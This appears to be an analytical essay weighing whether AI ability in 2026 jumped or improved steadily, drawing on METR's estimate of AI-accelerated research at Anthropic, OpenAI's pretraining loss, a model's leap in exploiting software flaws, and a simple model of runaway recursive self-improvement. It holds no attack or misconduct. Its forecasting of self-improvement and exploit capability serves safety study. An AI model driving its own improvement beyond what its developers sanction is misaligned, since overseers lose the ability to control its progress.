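The clearest evidence that checking matters comes from mathematical tasks that have no quick check. Yuen complained that Astra's paper explained routine material at length, then introduced its central idea deep in the text without comment. Glazer agreed that the model's weakest point was that it couldn't tell which parts of a proof people would find hard. An OpenAI researcher added that Astra was not posing interesting new conjectures or building new branches of mathematics. Astra solved problems beyond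 the best specialists but was mediocre at explaining mathematics. If it had crossed a general threshold in intelligence, its explanations and judgement should have improved too.

By 2025, how hard a problem was for people was already a poor guide to how hard it was for AI. No publicly available model solved the Olympiad problem that was easiest for people, which had a difficulty rating of 5. This was because people can see the main step at once in a picture, while the models that did solve it, which were not publicly available, needed paragraphs of algebra.

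Overall, the evidence favours the view that AI ability improved fairly steadily and reached a range of difficulty containing many problems particularly suited to the method. It supports the 2024 premise that small gains in ability can bring large gains in accomplishment, at least where people have left many problems just out of reach. It gives much less support to the premise that a small change in inputs can make ability itself jump, however much AI-assisted research contributed to building the models.

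Human help makes AI's ability in research mathematics hard to measure. Epoch AI used to count a problem in its collection of 50 open problems as solved by AI only if the AI had worked alone. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* reports that the organization added a category for joint work in September 2026, because people directing AI had solved several problems that they probably would not have solved without it. In such cases, a small improvement in the model might let a person and an AI together solve a problem that neither could solve alone.

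### A jump in exploiting software flaws

For comparison, AI progress in computer security has been measured on a continuous scale. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as a leap in the ability to find and exploit software flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 tests, mostly of exploiting flaws, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

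This is a departure from a smooth trend, and it happened near expert level, since one of the organisations that tried the model compared it to elite security researchers. But the jump was modest compared with the one in the 2024 argument. The model was released in April with abilities that would have arrived around November on the trend. Developers preparing for AI of that kind had half a year less than expected, which matters a good deal in practice but is far less than the decades that separate an ordinary career from Einstein's.

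Wiblin points out in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* that steady improvement does not rule out huge jumps in practical impact, so even a model exactly on trend could have had a sudden effect. If an attacker can complete every step but one, the attack fails, but a slightly better model may complete the last step.

Epoch AI could not tell how large the gain was in finding flaws, as opposed to exploiting them. The number of serious flaws reported by 21 organisations was 142 per cent above its 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. After the maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked program, had searched it with several AI tools, Mythos Preview found one more flaw, a minor one.

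## How much of the recent speed-up comes from AI improving AI

The companies that built the record-setting models of 2026 use AI heavily in their own research. The more this help contributed to the models' gains, the weaker those gains are as evidence that AI ability could jump without self-improvement. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each released some information on how much AI contributed, and it is not all consistent.

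### Anthropic's capability index

The most detailed study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks, interviewing about 15 Anthropic employees and examining internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. The team's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score.

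Since October 2025 this index has grown 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic therefore made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the old rate. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. The index covers only well-specified tasks.

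METR guesses that AI's help accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. Outsiders cannot check the 80 per cent estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

In August Anthropic published a report that put AI's boost to its research speed below twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic called a factor above 2 plausible in a private version, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at 2. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate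 it sustained before AI helped much, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra adds that Anthropic said in a securities filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, but it based this on what it expected from future models, so the statement adds little to METR's measurement.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

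Models first learn to predict text, which is called pretraining, and then go through reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all measured on the same unseen sample of OpenAI's own code.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these data for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, the probability that a model assigns to the correct next token used to rise by about 2 per cent a year and now rises by about 17 per cent. A scaling law would instead predict smaller absolute falls as the loss shrinks.

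AI's help is one possible cause of the speed-up, but *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a page of comments on LessWrong, proposes a more mundane one. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research and then used computing power it had already accumulated, loss would fall quickly for a while without any help from AI. If this explanation is right, the fast phase will end when OpenAI has caught up.

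The figures also have technical weaknesses. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that the test sample is small, that the way OpenAI divides text into tokens changed between models, and that Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact. The blog's author doubts that Ord is right.

Loss and ability have also moved separately. GPT-4o and o3, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length, had roughly the same pretraining loss, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives their capability scores as 127 and 149 and credits much of the gain to reinforcement learning. In 2026 the reverse happened. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports on a METR research note about why loss improved well beyond its trend while two capability indexes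 showed no unusual gain. The note suggests that models differ in how much they gain from longer answers. That is only a hypothesis, but the mismatch counts against the 2024 argument's premise about inputs.

### Google DeepMind's two accounts

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

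Weeks later the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) describes the approach as AI systems helping scientists design, train and debug successor systems, which is AI-assisted research.

Both statements can be true. AI's help could be a major factor in a steady trend if it replaced other sources of progress that were running out. Kavukcuoglu may also have been describing a change that the October index was too early to show. But a remark in an interview is much weaker evidence than a measured index, and a faster release schedule does not show that ability is rising faster.

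### AI as a researcher

Choosing what to test is often harder in research than writing code. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured that skill separately from coding. The model or person under test designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while one fixed coding agent ran every experiment. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt among 24 recruited experts.

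That efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. If the trend was steady, AI matched the best human attempts only three or four months before Opus 5.5. As in mathematics, a constant rate of improvement could have been enough to produce the jump.

Larger projects are still difficult for AI. In a note on what it calls the expenditure horizon, METR (2026) writes that agents outperform people at low budgets but underperform them at high ones, citing two collections of AI research tasks, RE-Bench and PaperBench. METR's Anthropic study found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers saw "signs of life". A model may be good at choosing the next experiment but poor at running a research programme for months.

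Estimates of AI's overall effect on researchers vary widely. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI made research engineering at both OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.4 times as fast at the start of 2026 and 1.6 times as fast later. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) argues that if the code is as good and concise as before, several standard economic models imply that researchers' total output more than doubled, though some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree.

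### Is that enough to explain Anthropic's speed-up?

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45.

Experiment compute is the computing power researchers use to try out ideas. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is a different quantity.

The formula allows a rough check on METR's 80 per cent. By Genewein and colleagues' figures, better algorithms supply about 45 per cent of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale, and hardware and spending supply the rest. If only the algorithms sped up, they would have to improve about 2.6 times as fast as before to produce 80 per cent of the acceleration METR measured. That would require research labour to become five to six times as productive if experiment compute stayed on its old trend. Doubling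 labour would speed up software progress by a factor of 1.46, but overall progress by only about 1.2.

Most public estimates therefore put AI's help too low for it to explain the whole speed-up. The calculation assumes that the index rises in step with the logarithm of effective compute, and that assumption may be wrong. Kwa's figure is also a lower limit, and METR saw evidence that the public has not seen. But the gap is large enough to take other causes seriously.

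More experiments are one such cause. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has reason to buy them more computing power to test their ideas. Labour and experiment compute then need to grow only 2.6-fold each, and by Greenblatt's formula, labour accounts for 55 per cent of the gain. That is 44 of METR's 80, consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share falls below half. But how to count the extra compute is partly a matter of definition, because the company might not have bought it without the AI.

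### When help becomes a runaway loop

AI's help does not by itself make progress accelerate forever. If each doubling in AI ability makes research *a* times as fast, but also uses up easy ideas so the next doubling takes *h* times as much work, then each doubling takes *h*/*a* times as long as the one before.

With a = 1.4 and h = 1.2, each doubling takes 86 per cent as long as the last. If the first takes six months, an unlimited number of doublings would take 6/(1 − 0.857), or 42 months, in total. Real systems would reach physical limits first, but progress would become extremely fast. With h = 1.6, each doubling takes 14 per cent longer than the last, so progress slows even though AI helps more each time. When a and h are equal, the pace stays constant.

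METR's finding that the rate doubled does not give either number. AI tools that made research twice as fast and then stopped improving would double the slope of a progress chart, but the slope would then stay constant, whereas in a runaway loop it would keep rising.

### Telling a step from a loop

A step in ability differs from both because it moves the line up once, and progress then continues at roughly its old rate. If the step occurs at a certain level of ability, as the 2024 argument implies, every laboratory that reaches that level should see it, whatever the date. An acceleration caused by spending should follow the spending and fade when budgets stop growing so fast.

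The known changes of pace came at very different times.

| Measure | Change began | New rate relative to old |
|---|---|---|
| Best score of any company on Epoch AI's index | April 2024 | 1.9 times |
| METR's time horizons | October 2024 | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic's capability index | October 2025 | 1.9 times |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | February 2026 | 7.1 times |
| Google DeepMind's capability index | None by October 2026 | Unchanged |

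Epoch AI, the source of the 2024 figures, links them to reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning. AI agents were too weak at the time to have caused much of the change. nostalgebraist (2026), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of comments on LessWrong, responded to METR's report by looking at each company separately. The 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models, and Anthropic's showed nothing similar until late 2025. Each company's rate of progress roughly doubled once and was nearly constant before and after. The simplest reading is that Anthropic began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI did.

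If that is right, Anthropic's acceleration did not require a feedback loop or an ability threshold. OpenAI's progress sped up when its models were at roughly the level of GPT-4o, which scored 127 on Epoch AI's index. By November 2025, Anthropic's models had long since passed that level, and the best score on the index was about 154, for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The two companies therefore sped up at different levels of ability, as they would if a new training method were spreading.

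A further analysis by Epoch AI supports the same explanation. Progress sped up on three of its four measures when reasoning models arrived, but continued at the same rate on an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual programming tasks. WeirdML gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that developers have neglected in recent reinforcement learning. A general rise in intelligence should have sped up progress on WeirdML too.

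The gains from such a method may not last. *METR Time Horizons* reports that the length of task AI can complete has recently doubled about every three and a half months, compared with every seven months on the older trend. It predicts a slowdown once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of compute. A company can quickly increase a small part of its training budget a hundredfold, but not the whole budget.

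The timing is also evidence against AI's help having started the speed-up at Anthropic. The rate changed in October 2025, before the larger engineering speed-ups of 2026, and METR suspects other factors for that period. AI's help could still have kept progress fast after the first effect of the new training faded. At Google DeepMind, AI wrote most of the code while the company's index kept rising at its old rate, which shows that AI's share of code is a poor measure of its share of research.

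Claude Mythos is the best candidate for a sudden jump in AI ability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that Anthropic's public models fit a single jump at Mythos with no other change of pace. Adding the company's unreleased models rules this out, because their results show progress continuing at a faster rate. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's data and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep also fits well. Several different curves fit the data because there are so few models.

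Mythos reportedly belongs to a larger class of model than its predecessors, so even a real jump in its ability might reflect a decision to spend more on one training run. Release schedules also make jumps harder for outsiders to interpret, because a company that improves its internal models every few weeks but releases one every six months will appear to advance in steps.

### The missing experiment

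The most useful test would be to train models of several sizes around the current frontier with the same data, code and reinforcement learning, so that AI could not improve the recipe between runs. If ability still rose sharply between two neighbouring sizes, AI-assisted research would not be the cause. Repeating some of the smaller runs with different random starting weights would show how much was luck. Nobody outside the AI companies has seen the results of such a test.

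If each model used half the compute of the next larger one, training the whole series would take less than twice the compute of the largest run, however many sizes it included. Companies already train smaller models to choose settings, so they may have some of the data. The tests would have to include hard problems that need complete solutions as well as work that can earn partial credit. The models would also need to range from below to above the level of the best human experts, which Jones's networks did not have to do in Hex.

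In a second experiment, a company could measure how much AI contributes to improving AI. It would randomly assign similar research projects to teams with and without its newest AI, give them equal compute, and compare how much each team improved a model. Repeating this with each new generation of AI would show whether AI's contribution grows faster than the problems get harder, which is the comparison between a and h.

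Published loss curves cannot replace these experiments. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) released Anthropic's curve in response to OpenAI but warned that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning. Companies also use different test texts and divide them into tokens differently, so their curves can't show whether OpenAI and Anthropic sped up at the same level.

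### A step that starts the loop

The causes could also combine. METR's expenditure horizon is the budget above which people get better results than agents on a given problem. It exists because extra spending on agents reaches diminishing returns sooner than extra spending on people.

Suppose the results of both rise with the logarithm of the budget. Agents start ahead by a fixed amount A, but people gain more from each increase, and the difference between the two slopes is d. People catch up when

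ln(budget) = A/d.

When the budget is measured in thousands of dollars, A = 2 and d = 0.5 give a horizon of about $55,000. Halving d to 0.25 raises it to about $3 million. As d approaches zero, the horizon grows without limit, and once d reaches zero, no budget would let people catch up. METR notes that if this happened across all frontier AI research, that research would count as automated by many definitions.

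This is the kind of threshold effect the 2024 argument depends on, since a modest gain in how well agents handle long projects could let them do vastly more research. That gain need not come from self-improvement. But agents would then do the research that produces the next gain, and a self-improvement loop that had been too weak to matter could become the main source of progress. The threshold depends on how agents compare with ordinary research teams, so it could be well below Einstein's level.

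The effects would take time to appear, because the agents would first have to discover something worth including in a training run, and the largest runs take three to four months by outside estimates. If Mythos was a step of this kind, its first effects on later models would have appeared only in the second half of 2026.
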